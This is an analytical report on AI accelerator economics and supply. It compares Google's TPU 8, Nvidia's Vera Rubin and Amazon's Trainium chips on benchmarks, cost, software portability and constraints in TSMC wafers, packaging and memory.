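Most customers pay far more than SemiAnalysis's hourly costs. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, listed a B200 at $9.36 an hour on demand in July, more than five times the hourly cost of owning one. At that price, the million tokens that cost 5.4 cents in the table would cost 29 cents. A small customer may save more by negotiating a lower rental price than by switching chips.

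### Training results from MLPerf

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks that companies run on their own systems under common rules. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. In the latest round, published on 16 November 2026, Google Cloud had ten results on Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Google (2026), which mentioned none on TPU 8. Nvidia's Vera Rubin appeared for the first time, so no public training test has yet compared the two companies' newest chips.

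Nvidia compared Vera Rubin with GB300, its previous rack system, on all seven tests. The gain per GPU ranged from 1.4 times on a recommendation model to about twice on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, as NVIDIA (2026) reports. With 1,024 GPUs, the DeepSeek test took 4.14 minutes on Vera Rubin and 8.03 on GB300. In terms of the formula:

1,024 GPUs × 4.14 minutes = 71 GPU-hours

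1,024 GPUs × 8.03 minutes = 137 GPU-hours

Vera Rubin is therefore cheaper for this job if an hour on it costs less than 1.9 times an hour on GB300. The limit is 1.5 or 1.6 times on four of the other tests and 1.4 times on two. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rises by 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, so higher prices may offset much of the gain in speed. Software improvements after launch could add further speed, and Nvidia has already recorded faster times on three tests in unofficial reruns.

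In the same results, Nvidia kept more than 97% of the ideal speedup on DeepSeek-V3 when it went from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs, or from about four racks to fifteen. That is good evidence that a 72-GPU rack isn't much of a handicap in training at this scale. It is much weaker evidence about runs on 100,000 chips, for which Google designed TPU 8t and its Virgo network.

Nvidia was the only supplier with results on every test, and its chips ran 80% of the entries in the division where everyone must train the same models. That share partly reflects how many companies sell Nvidia systems. Schilling (2026) judged in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1*, his report for the German site Hardwareluxx, that Google was keeping pace. But the training results measure speed, not price, and a slower system can still be cheaper.

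MLPerf also has an inference test called Endpoints. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Vera Rubin did more than ten times as much agent work per watt as Nvidia's previous generation. This is stronger evidence for Nvidia's claim of a very large gain for agents than the company's own projections are. But it compares one Nvidia system with another, and it measures work per watt rather than per dollar.

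### Nvidia's Groq-based racks

Nvidia's closest equivalent to TPU 8i is Groq 3 LPX, a rack of inference chips based on technology Nvidia licensed from Groq. Customers install it beside Vera Rubin racks. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the Rubin GPU, the Vera processor and Groq 3 as handling different phases of the work.

Groq relied on fast on-chip SRAM far more than Google does. Its original chip had 230 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. A model with 397 billion one-byte weights would fill more than 1,700 of those chips, but each chip could read its share of the weights almost instantly, so a single user got tokens very quickly. TPU 8i keeps the weights in HBM, so a model needs far fewer chips, but they read the weights more slowly.

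Pairing the two kinds of rack lets Nvidia keep bulky data, such as long conversations, in the GPUs' HBM and give the Groq chips the steps that gain most from speed. But the customer has to buy both kinds of rack and keep both busy. Google's TPU 8i compromises between speed and capacity in one chip, which is simpler to run.

Nvidia projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt on models with a trillion or more weights, presumably compared with Blackwell. The projection covers services from a free tier to an "ultra" tier priced at $150, apparently per million tokens. If many users will pay such prices for speed, Nvidia has a strong answer to TPU 8i. Since Huang expected most data centers to use only Vera Rubin, TPUs and GPUs will probably still compete for ordinary inference.

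### What CUDA does, and what does the same job on TPUs

Even if a TPU is cheaper to run, a company that already uses GPUs has to move its software to switch. Nvidia's CUDA lets programmers write kernels in an extended version of C++. Kernels are small programs that run on thousands of a GPU's arithmetic units at once. CUDA also includes a compiler, tools for finding errors and delays, and libraries of finished kernels for common jobs such as multiplying matrices or exchanging data between GPUs. Nvidia's engineers have tuned these libraries for each generation of chips.

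Most AI developers never write a kernel. They describe their models in PyTorch, a free Python framework that Meta's researchers started, and PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries when it runs on an Nvidia GPU. Much of CUDA's hold on the market comes from this arrangement, because a new model normally works on Nvidia's chips without developers having to think about the hardware.

On TPUs, three Google tools divide up the same job:

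- JAX is a Python framework in which developers describe a model's calculations, much as they would in PyTorch.
- XLA is a compiler. It examines a large part of the calculation at once, combines steps, decides how to arrange the data, and produces instructions for the TPU.
- Pallas is a language for writing kernels by hand when XLA's version is too slow.

This approach suits Google's chips because XLA can plan calculation and communication together. XLA also hides changes in the hardware. Gupta and Mugazambi say code that runs on Ironwood also runs on TPU 8, with XLA handling the new Boardfly network. A company that already uses TPUs should therefore find moving to TPU 8 much easier than first moving from CUDA to TPUs.

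XLA's disadvantage is that it has to compile a calculation before the chip can run it, and may have to recompile when the data changes shape. PyTorch developers are used to "eager" execution, in which each instruction runs immediately and they can inspect the result. PyTorch/XLA, the version of PyTorch for TPUs that Google released in 2020, had no eager mode. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), it also compiled very slowly, required developers to mark which parts of their code to compile, and was slow to support new PyTorch features.

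A later tool, TorchAX, translated PyTorch models into JAX. This let Google reuse its mature JAX software, but the extra translation caused new problems. Popular programs for serving models, such as vLLM, had to bypass parts of their normal PyTorch code to use TorchAX.

### Native PyTorch on TPUs

In mid-2025, Google and Meta began work on TorchTPU, new software for running PyTorch on TPUs. It was in preview when Google launched TPU 8 in April 2026. The two companies released the code publicly on 20 October, and Simpson says some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it for training and inference. It is still in active development, and the PyTorch documentation says it will replace PyTorch/XLA.

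With TorchTPU, PyTorch treats a TPU as an ordinary device, like a GPU. A developer can run code eagerly to find mistakes, then have XLA compile it for speed. In the simplest case, moving a model to a TPU means changing "cuda" to "tpu" in one line. *TorchTPU*, Google's April account of the project, set the goal that developers shouldn't have to change a program's core logic.

There is good evidence that models will run. The TorchTPU team tested the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and reports that they work without special preparation. Google has also used the software to train models on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips. 智东西 reports that inference throughput at the Indian AI company Zenteiq.ai more than quadrupled after it adopted the software, though such a gain depends heavily on how inefficient the earlier system was.

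Getting a model to run well on a TPU is harder than getting it to run at all. Simpson says the one-line change won't reach a TPU's peak speed, because the model's dimensions, its basic operations and the way developers split it between chips may all suit a GPU better. InfoQ's *Google and Meta Open-Source TorchTPU to Bring Native PyTorch Support* (2026) likewise lists hardware-specific optimizations among TorchTPU's features. TorchTPU still uses XLA and Pallas underneath, and Ibarra and colleagues expect engineers to keep writing TPU kernels for fast inference. They estimate that a model whose shapes fit the TPU takes weeks of tuning, while one whose shapes don't fit needs new kernels just to match a GPU.

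TorchTPU removes much of the work of trying a TPU but less of the work of getting full value from it. It still threatens CUDA, because a company that can run its own model on a TPU in an afternoon can find out whether a larger move would be worthwhile and show Nvidia the result.

### Who can afford to switch

The hourly costs in SemiAnalysis's test give a rough idea of how large a customer has to be. Moving from B200s to Ironwood saved 52 cents per chip-hour, or about $4,600 per chip in a year of continuous use. Suppose the move takes ten engineers six months, at $500,000 a year each:

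10 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $2.5 million

A developer with 100,000 chips would recover this in about two days. A company with 64 chips would save $292,000 a year, so it would need almost nine years, longer than the chips are likely to stay useful. Both would also have to keep the software up to date, and a small company may not have anyone who can write a TPU kernel.

Large developers can also choose their next model's dimensions to make full use of a TPU's multipliers, while a company that downloads a model has to accept the dimensions it comes with.

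Many ordinary companies pay for a finished model such as Gemini or Claude, and the supplier decides which chips to use. Their spending can move to TPUs without any effort on their part. Companies that serve a popular open model themselves have to choose their chips, but they can benefit from tuning that others have done. Google is working with the groups behind vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, to include TPU support. As of September, both groups still concentrated on Nvidia's chips when a new model came out. Google planned to add support for Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, two large open models, after Qwen3.5.

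A company with unusual models and its own CUDA kernels has the least to gain from switching to TPUs. It would have to rewrite those kernels in Pallas or in a language such as Helion, which TorchTPU can translate for the TPU. Staying with Nvidia will probably cost it less, even where the TPU is cheaper, unless it spends many millions of dollars a year on computing.

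## Whether Google can get enough chips made

Google can supply only as many TPUs as its suppliers can make. In October it told investors that customers had already contracted for every TPU available. Kitson reports that Google said in November it would add suppliers to deal with shortages of production capacity and memory. Vahdat didn't say whether the new suppliers would include MediaTek or Marvell, an American chip designer.

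Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it makes, so all output figures are outside estimates. GF Securities expected 4.5 million for 2026. In April, The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* put the figure at 4.3 million. *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck*, from the investor site Rallies, reports that Google cut its target from 4 million to 3 million, but this is unconfirmed.

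### Design partners

Nvidia designs its own GPUs, so Google doesn't compete with it for design partners. Broadcom disclosed in April that its arrangements with Google can run through 2031. Google's August agreement with Marvell covers part of the same period, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Google expands Marvell partnership for custom AI chips* (2026). Neither Broadcom's nor Marvell's filing shows how Google will divide its orders. MediaTek apparently designs TPU 8i, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Broadcom was once expected to have the majority share, but Morningstar analyst William Kerwin thinks the split could be more even, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, expects several design suppliers to share the generation after next.

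More design partners won't necessarily mean more chips, because Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell all rely on TSMC. A partner helps most if it brings its own capacity. For example, MediaTek, a large maker of phone chips, could use some of its TSMC allocation for TPUs.

### Wafers from TSMC

TSMC prints chips on silicon wafers, and its most advanced production lines are the scarcest. TPU 8 very probably uses the 3-nanometer process, since JPMorgan expects Google to move to 2 nanometers only with the next generation, v9. Nvidia's Vera Rubin also uses 3 nanometers, so the two companies compete directly for the same production capacity.

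TSMC had raised its target for 3-nanometer production to 165,000 wafers a month by March, according to Zeng (2026) of IDC, but this wasn't enough to meet demand. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon had recently gained more of the 3-nanometer lines. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* described Broadcom as short of wafers too.

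Nvidia is in a better position partly because it ordered earlier. TrendForce (2026) reported in April that Nvidia had anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging, memory and the special glass cloth used in circuit boards, while Google was slower to secure components. But *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) found in July that Nvidia doesn't have all it wants either.

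### Advanced packaging

An accelerator's processor and memory come from different factories, and a packaging plant has to join them. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring that carries data between them. TSMC makes interposers on wafers, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers too.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES estimate that Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts the 2025 supply for all chips at only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. JPMorgan projected 18,000 wafers for MediaTek in 2026 and 55,000 in 2027, according to the trading platform iTiger.

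The number of TPUs that fit on a wafer depends on the size of the package. About 16 of the largest interposers that TSMC makes with the TPU's version of CoWoS would fit. At that rate, MediaTek's allocation is enough for:

2026: 18,000 × 16 = 288,000 TPUs

2027: 55,000 × 16 = 880,000 TPUs

If MediaTek handles all of TPU 8i, Google's new inference chip, then 8i would make up less than a tenth of Google's TPU output in 2026. Most of the rest would be Ironwood and TPU 8t. That may help explain why 8i was still not on general sale in early December.

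The same arithmetic can be used to roughly check total output. TSMC could package about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and investors quoted by TrendForce in June 2026 expected 120,000 to 140,000 a month during 2026. If capacity rose steadily to 130,000 by December, TSMC would package about 1.2 million wafers over the year. Nvidia's reservation would leave 350,000 to 400,000 for everyone else. Google would need about 190,000 of those to make 3 million TPUs and 280,000 to make 4.5 million. Making 4.5 million would leave very little for AMD, Amazon and Broadcom's other customers, so 2026 output was probably closer to 3 million unless Google's packages are much smaller than assumed here.

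Google and Nvidia don't compete for exactly the same packaging lines yet. TPUs use CoWoS-S, which has a one-piece interposer, while Nvidia's recent GPUs use CoWoS-L, which joins chips with small silicon bridges and allows larger packages. The difference doesn't help Google much, because JPMorgan thinks TSMC is unlikely to expand CoWoS-S. Two outside packaging companies, Amkor and ASE, were being certified for TPU work, but JPMorgan expected no significant TPU shipments from them in 2026. JPMorgan expects Broadcom's v9 to use CoWoS-L, which would make Google compete directly with Nvidia for packaging.

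The investors TrendForce quoted expected the CoWoS shortage to ease, with the gap between supply and demand shrinking from 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. They put total capacity, including that of TSMC's partners, at nearly 200,000 wafers a month.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that Nvidia's share of HBM consumption rose from about 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025. All three are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

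TPU 8 uses HBM3e memory and Nvidia's Vera Rubin uses the newer HBM4, so Google and Nvidia aren't buying identical parts. But the same companies make both kinds of memory and have to split their factory capacity between the two.

Each TPU needs six to eight stacks of memory, according to Republic World (2025). With 36 gigabytes per stack, the usual size for a 12-layer HBM3e stack, that matches the two chips in the April launch:

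TPU 8t: 216 ÷ 36 = 6 stacks

TPU 8i: 288 ÷ 36 = 8 stacks

The memory for three TPU 8i inference chips would therefore be enough for four TPU 8t training chips. A memory shortage limits TPU 8i more than TPU 8t, even though Google hopes to win the most business in inference.

Nvidia can also afford to pay more for memory. A Rubin GPU has as much HBM as TPU 8i but brings in roughly three to four times the revenue, counting the equipment around it. If memory makers raised their prices sharply, Google's margin on TPU sales would shrink before Nvidia's did.

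Even so, Nvidia may not get enough memory for its next GPU, Rubin Ultra. Liu and Liu report in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* that this is partly why Nvidia has tested versions with less memory than it originally announced.

### Assembly and power

Server assembly is easier to find. Inventec builds servers for Google's TPUs, and all the large Taiwanese server makers want custom-chip work because it has better margins than Nvidia's servers, according to DIGITIMES. Parts for the racks are a bigger problem. Broadcom has named optical components and circuit boards as limits on its supply, and TPU pods use a lot of optical links.

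The finished racks then need a building with power. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) reports that Google discussed this limit at a Taiwanese industry conference in September. Nvidia runs few data centers, but its customers compete with Google for the same sites and grid connections.

Morgan Stanley's price of $27 billion per gigawatt and the $35,000 price per chip imply about 770,000 TPUs per gigawatt, or 1.3 kilowatts per TPU. At that rate, five million new TPUs would need 6.5 gigawatts, and the 8.84 million that GF Securities forecasts for 2027 would need 11.5 gigawatts.

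### Intel's part

Reports that Google will use Intel's factories mostly concern packaging. Intel's method, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges under the edges where chips meet, so it doesn't need a large interposer. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes it as the only credible alternative to TSMC's CoWoS, which is sold out through 2027. In July, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) said Google had reportedly chosen a version of EMIB over CoWoS-L for a v9 chip code-named Humufish. JPMorgan expects Broadcom's v9 to use CoWoS-L. That may be a different chip from Humufish, or Google may have changed its plans.

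The order is plausible but unconfirmed. In June, TrendForce attributed it to GuruFocus and added "if confirmed". TrendForce also compared the 3 million chips with a Morgan Stanley forecast of just over 6 million TPUs for 2027 and 2028 combined, and concluded that Intel could handle about half of 2028 output. But that forecast appears to combine Morgan Stanley's old estimates of 3 million for 2027 and 3.2 million for 2028, which it replaced in December 2025. If Intel packaged 3 million TPUs in 2028, that would be 43% of the 7 million Morgan Stanley now expects that year, or 20% to 25% of the 12 to 15 million Fubon expects.

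Having Intel package the chips would not ease the wafer shortage, because TSMC would presumably still make the processors. Google would also have to commit early because, according to TechSpot, a package designed for Intel's EMIB doesn't fit TSMC's CoWoS-L without changes. SK Hynix was still testing its memory with EMIB in June.

Intel's yield, the share of packages that work, was reportedly about 90%. At that rate, Google would need parts for about 3.3 million TPUs to get 3 million working ones. If it couldn't salvage anything from the failed packages, it would lose more than 300,000 sets of processors and scarce memory.

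Google may also avoid CoWoS altogether with a chip called Frozen V2, which uses SRAM on the silicon as its memory. *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects early production in 2027 and full production by 2028. If Frozen V2 can take over some of the work of serving Gemini, Google would have more ordinary TPUs for customers.

### Who gets the TPUs

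Google has to divide its TPUs between its own services, customers who rent them in its cloud, and buyers who install them elsewhere. Vahdat says Google has nearly 100 TPU customers. Anthropic's October 2025 agreement alone, for up to a million chips, could take a fifth to a third of a year's output at 2026 levels.

Selling a TPU is probably the least profitable choice. At a 30% margin, Google makes $10,500 on a $35,000 chip. It would make the same amount by renting the chip out continuously for five years at a profit of only 24 cents an hour. SemiAnalysis put Google's cost for Ironwood at $1.03 an hour, so a rental price of $1.27 would be enough. In a shortage, Google can very likely charge more than that.

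Selling TPUs makes more sense for Google when it is short of power than when it is short of chips. A TPU without a powered building can't serve Gemini or a cloud customer, so Google gives up little by selling it to someone who has a powered site. When chips are scarcer, each one Google sells slows down its own services or its cloud. Kitson mentions chips and memory when describing Google's limits, which suggests that outside sales did hold back the rest of the company in late 2026.

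Google can't simply put Gemini first, because it has promised capacity to Anthropic and others under long contracts. Customers without a reservation will probably wait longest. Google can offer some of them Nvidia GPUs instead, so a shortage of TPUs can increase Nvidia's sales to Google.

### Which forecasts are feasible

The table compares forecasts of TPU output with the packaging they would need, based on 16 TPUs per wafer. It uses 8 per wafer for Fubon's forecast, because v9 will apparently have four compute dies and need a much larger package. The whole industry should be able to package about 2.4 million wafers a year by the end of 2026.

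| Forecast | TPUs | Wafers needed | Share of 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 2027 | 5 million | 310,000 | 13% |
| GF Securities, 2027 | 8.84 million | 550,000 | 23% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2028 | 7 million | 440,000 | 18% |
| Fubon, 2028 | 12 to 15 million | 1.5 to 1.9 million | 63% to 78% |
| The Next Web, 2028 | Over 35 million | 2.2 million | 91% |

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 5 million TPUs for 2027 looks feasible with known capacity if Google gets enough memory. Meeting the GF Securities forecast would be possible but difficult. If Nvidia keeps half of all packaging capacity, Google would need almost half of the remainder, and Amkor and ASE would probably have to do some of the packaging. Alphabet would also have to spend more. At $24,500 each, 8.84 million TPUs would cost $217 billion, though buyers would pay for some of them. Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence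 for AI* gives Alphabet's total capital spending plan for 2026 as $195 billion to $205 billion.

Fubon's forecast depends on capacity that didn't exist in late 2026. Even if Intel packaged 3 million of the TPUs, the other 9 to 12 million would need about half to two thirds of the industry's end-2026 packaging capacity, in a year when Fubon also expects Nvidia to supply 12.4 million GPUs. TSMC and its partners are expanding, so the forecast isn't impossible, but new packaging lines, 2-nanometer wafers and memory would all have to arrive on time. The figure of 35 million is not credible as a count of finished accelerators, because making that many would take nearly all of the end-2026 capacity even if the packages were no larger than today's.

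Morgan Stanley's forecast of $84 billion in TPU sales for 2027 probably requires Google to make well over 5 million TPUs that year, or to put outside buyers ahead of its own services. At $35,000 each, the forecast amounts to about 2.4 million TPUs. If Google made only 5 million, it would have 2.6 million left for itself and its cloud, down from the 2.8 million or more it probably kept in 2026, even on the lowest estimate of output. Its computing capacity would still grow because the newer chips are faster, but Google seems unlikely to accept fewer new TPUs for Gemini and its cloud while both are short of them.

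## How Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia compare

A developer that can't get enough TPUs can also turn to Amazon, which runs leading AI models on its own chips on a very large scale. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and rents out its chips through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It has produced two lines of AI chips, Inferentia and Trainium.

### Whether Google copied Amazon's split

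Amazon announced separate chips for training and inference years before Google did so in April 2026, as people often remarked. It announced Inferentia in 2018 as a cheaper way to run finished models, and Trainium in 2020 for training. But the two lines were never as different as TPU 8t and 8i. Inferentia2, from 2023, has the same two processor cores and 32 gigabytes of HBM as the first Trainium, and differs mainly in how the chips connect to one another.

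Since then Amazon has focused on Trainium, and it has apparently announced no third Inferentia. Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, an article on Amazon's site, lists three chip families but not Inferentia: Trainium for AI training and inference, Graviton for general computing, and Nitro for networking, storage and security. Constellation Research noted the change in *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* in December 2025, when AWS said customers were also using its training chip heavily for inference. By April 2026, Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies use finished models, ran most of its inference on Trainium, according to Amazon's letter to shareholders.

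By the time Google split its TPU line in two, Amazon had largely merged Trainium and Inferentia. Trainium had even turned out to be better at inference than at training. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, attribute this to its software, which long supported too few operations for researchers' constantly changing experiments.

Amazon moved back toward specialized chips on 1 December 2026 with Trainium3SR, which pairs its current chip, Trainium3, with a new inference chip. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the new chip then generates the answer, using on-chip SRAM instead of HBM (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

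Amazon demonstrated the system on Ergo, its new open-weight model. Ergo produced 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the second chip. It has 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. At half a byte per weight, and with one pass through the model for each token, the memory would have to deliver:

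55 billion × 0.5 bytes × 2,200 = about 60 terabytes a second

That is the full memory bandwidth of twelve Trainium3 chips for one user. Amazon designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together, so other models may gain less. The system is in limited preview, and more capacity is due over the next few months.

Trainium3SR resembles Nvidia's pairing of Vera Rubin and Groq racks more than TPU 8i, which handles both the prompt and the answer. All three companies are probably responding to the same demand for faster agents, so there's little reason to think any of them copied how another divides work between chips. Google's TPU has influenced Amazon's chips, though, and SemiAnalysis nicknamed Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's cheap house brand.

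### Trainium3 and TPU 8 on paper

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Amazon's largest tightly linked system, the Trn3 UltraServer, connects up to 144 of the chips and reaches 362 petaflops on eight-bit numbers, according to Amazon (2025). The company says this is up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer.

The figures below for a single Trainium3 chip come from Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3*. Google advertises TPU 8 speeds in four-bit petaflops, so the table halves them for comparison with Amazon's eight-bit figure.

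| | Trainium3 | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak eight-bit petaflops | 2.52 | About 6.3 | About 5 |
| HBM capacity | 144 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM speed (TB per second) | 4.9 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Chips in largest linked system | 144 | 9,600 | 1,152, up to 1,024 active |
| Eight-bit exaflops in that system | 0.36 | About 60 | About 5 |

TPU 8t is 2.5 times as fast as Trainium3 when both are measured in the same number format. It would seem five times as fast if their speeds were compared without converting them to the same format.

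The difference in system size matters less for inference than for training. An UltraServer has almost 21 terabytes of HBM, and Ergo's weights would fill only about 1.1 terabytes at one byte per weight. A large training run has to spread over many UltraServers and send more of its data over slower links. Amazon says it can join up to a million Trainium chips in a cluster, about the same number Google gives for TPUs.

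TPU 8's advantages were still mostly theoretical for Amazon's customers in early December 2026, because the chip was apparently not yet generally available. Those customers had been able to rent Trainium3 for a year.

### Trainium4

Amazon expects to put Trainium4 into production in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it aimed for six times Trainium3's computing performance and four times its memory bandwidth. A year later it raised those targets to ten and five times, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from the company's yearly conference. Part of the improvement came from AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments in parallel to reduce the chip's power use. They finished months of circuit optimization in less than a week and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient.

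Trainium4's tenfold gain over Trainium3 is for four-bit arithmetic, which Trainium3 apparently does no faster than eight-bit. If so, Trainium4 will reach about 25 petaflops, twice as many as TPU 8t. Its memory would deliver 24.5 terabytes a second, nearly three times TPU 8i's 8.6. Amazon will also link up to 1,152 chips, eight times as many as now and the same number as in an 8i pod.

Power will limit how much of this gain a customer sees. In *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, Haranas (2026) quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying that Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. A customer would get about twice as much work from the same power, not ten times as much. Large computing deals are usually sized in gigawatts, so the twofold figure may be more useful.

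Amazon is also trying to make four-bit numbers more accurate with trellis coding, which rounds a sequence of weights together instead of rounding each one separately. The bits stored for earlier weights determine which values the next four bits can represent, so the chip can choose among many more than sixteen values overall without storing more bits. Diamant (2026), in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, reports that Trainium4 does this in hardware and reaches 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. If models keep their quality, developers could use four-bit numbers in more of their work, and a peak speed quoted in four bits would be a better guide to the speed they get.

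By the time Trainium4 arrives, its competitors will include Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and possibly Google's v9, so its lead over TPU 8 may not last long.

### What a test found about cost

SemiAnalysis, which had tested Ironwood in September, published results for Trainium3 in November. Its AgentX test replays real sessions of AI agents writing code. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other accelerator tested except Vera Rubin, whether users wanted fast answers or cheap ones. The comparison included Ironwood but not TPU 8.

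EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports two very different leads over Nvidia's GB300: 4%, and up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar. They are consistent if 4% is the difference in speed per chip. SemiAnalysis put the cost of a Trainium3 chip at $1.05, presumably per hour. If a GB300 chip costs about $2.30 an hour, the calculation is:

1.04 × ($2.30 ÷ $1.05) = 2.28

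This is plausible, because SemiAnalysis had put the closely related B300 at $2.26. If so, Trainium3's advantage over GB300 would come almost entirely from its lower price, as Ironwood's advantage over Nvidia's B200 did.

Trainium3's lead over Ironwood is more surprising, because Ironwood has faster memory and SemiAnalysis estimated a similar hourly cost, $1.03 to $1.21. The number format probably explains much of the lead. EconoTimes reported that the model, which has 744 billion weights, ran with four-bit weights. At half a byte each, Trainium3 can read 9.8 trillion weights a second. Ironwood has no four-bit arithmetic and would read 7.4 trillion a second at one byte each. TPU 8i can use four-bit numbers, so it should not have this disadvantage.

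Chen and colleagues also found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it reads data in small pieces. Nvidia's GPUs can't do this. Amazon's engineers helped validate these experiments, which lowers the risk of mistakes in using an unfamiliar chip, but the result would be stronger if someone repeated it without Amazon's help.

The test is a limited guide for buyers. Nvidia's system returned the first token sooner. Vera Rubin, which beat Trainium3, went on sale at AWS four days after SemiAnalysis published. The $1.05 is an estimated cost of ownership, not a rental price.

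### Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and to secure up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity. According to its amended S-1, Anthropic owes Amazon $110.0 billion. Not all of that will pay for Trainium, because Anthropic also uses tens of millions of Graviton cores.

The money probably wouldn't cover five gigawatts for ten years. Suppose that each chip needs 1.3 kilowatts, about as much as a TPU, so that a gigawatt supports 770,000 of them:

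770,000 × $1.05 × 8,760 hours = $7.1 billion a year

At that cost, before any profit for Amazon, $110 billion would pay for five gigawatts for about three years, or 1.5 gigawatts for ten years. So five gigawatts is best read as the most Anthropic can get, and the $110 billion is better evidence of firm demand.

Anthropic already uses Trainium for much of its work. Amazon runs Claude in Project Rainier, a group of data centers it built and calls the world's largest AI computing cluster. Schultz says that Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips. At the end of 2025, Garman said that Amazon had deployed just over a million Trainium processors for all its customers, so Anthropic probably uses most of the Trainium2 chips in service. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 both to serve users and for sampling during training.

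OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, with deliveries beginning in 2027, according to Amazon (2026). At the cost above, that would be worth at least $14 billion a year. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia are about six times as large in gigawatts. The Trainium commitment is firmer than anything on record between OpenAI and Google, whose reported TPU sale has no published terms. Jensen Huang said in April that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. That may have been nearly true of Trainium in 2026, but OpenAI's commitment makes it much less likely in 2027.

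Smaller companies use Trainium too. Uber is testing Trainium3 for the models behind its ride service, and the startup Odyssey reports getting nearly twice as much useful computing per dollar as it got from alternatives. Many more companies use Trainium through Bedrock without choosing it, because Amazon decides which chip processes their requests. But Amazon also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, so some of this demand also depends on Anthropic.

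### What Amazon's $25 billion includes

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on its second-quarter earnings call that chip revenue had passed an annual run rate of $25 billion, meaning a recent period's revenue projected over a year. That figure includes Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium, so revenue from AI chips alone must be lower, but Amazon doesn't publish the split.

The figure is also hard to compare with Nvidia's. Amazon mostly rents out its chips and receives the money over several years, while Nvidia records the full price when it sells one. In April, when the run rate was $20 billion, Jassy tried to adjust for this. He said the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chip business were a separate company that sold that year's output to AWS and others (Amazon, 2026). The same ratio would raise $25 billion to about $62 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion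 in the July quarter, or $356 billion a year at that rate, so even Amazon's adjusted figure is about a sixth as large.

Amazon's business is growing quickly from this smaller base. In October, Jassy said revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had risen more than twentyfold in a year, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Commitments can grow much faster than revenue because customers sign for several years at once. Two or three very large contracts could account for most of the increase.

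### How Amazon's and Google's strategies differ

Amazon makes a bolder public claim about price than Google does. It says customers have cut training costs by up to 50% compared with alternatives, while Google's main figures for TPU 8 compare it with Ironwood. The average saving on Amazon's chips is probably much smaller. Amazon says customers using Trainium and Graviton saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. At a run rate of $25 billion a year, customers spend $6.25 billion a quarter on Amazon's chips, so they would have paid a little over $8 billion without them. That is a saving of about 25%, or less if chip revenue rose after the second quarter.

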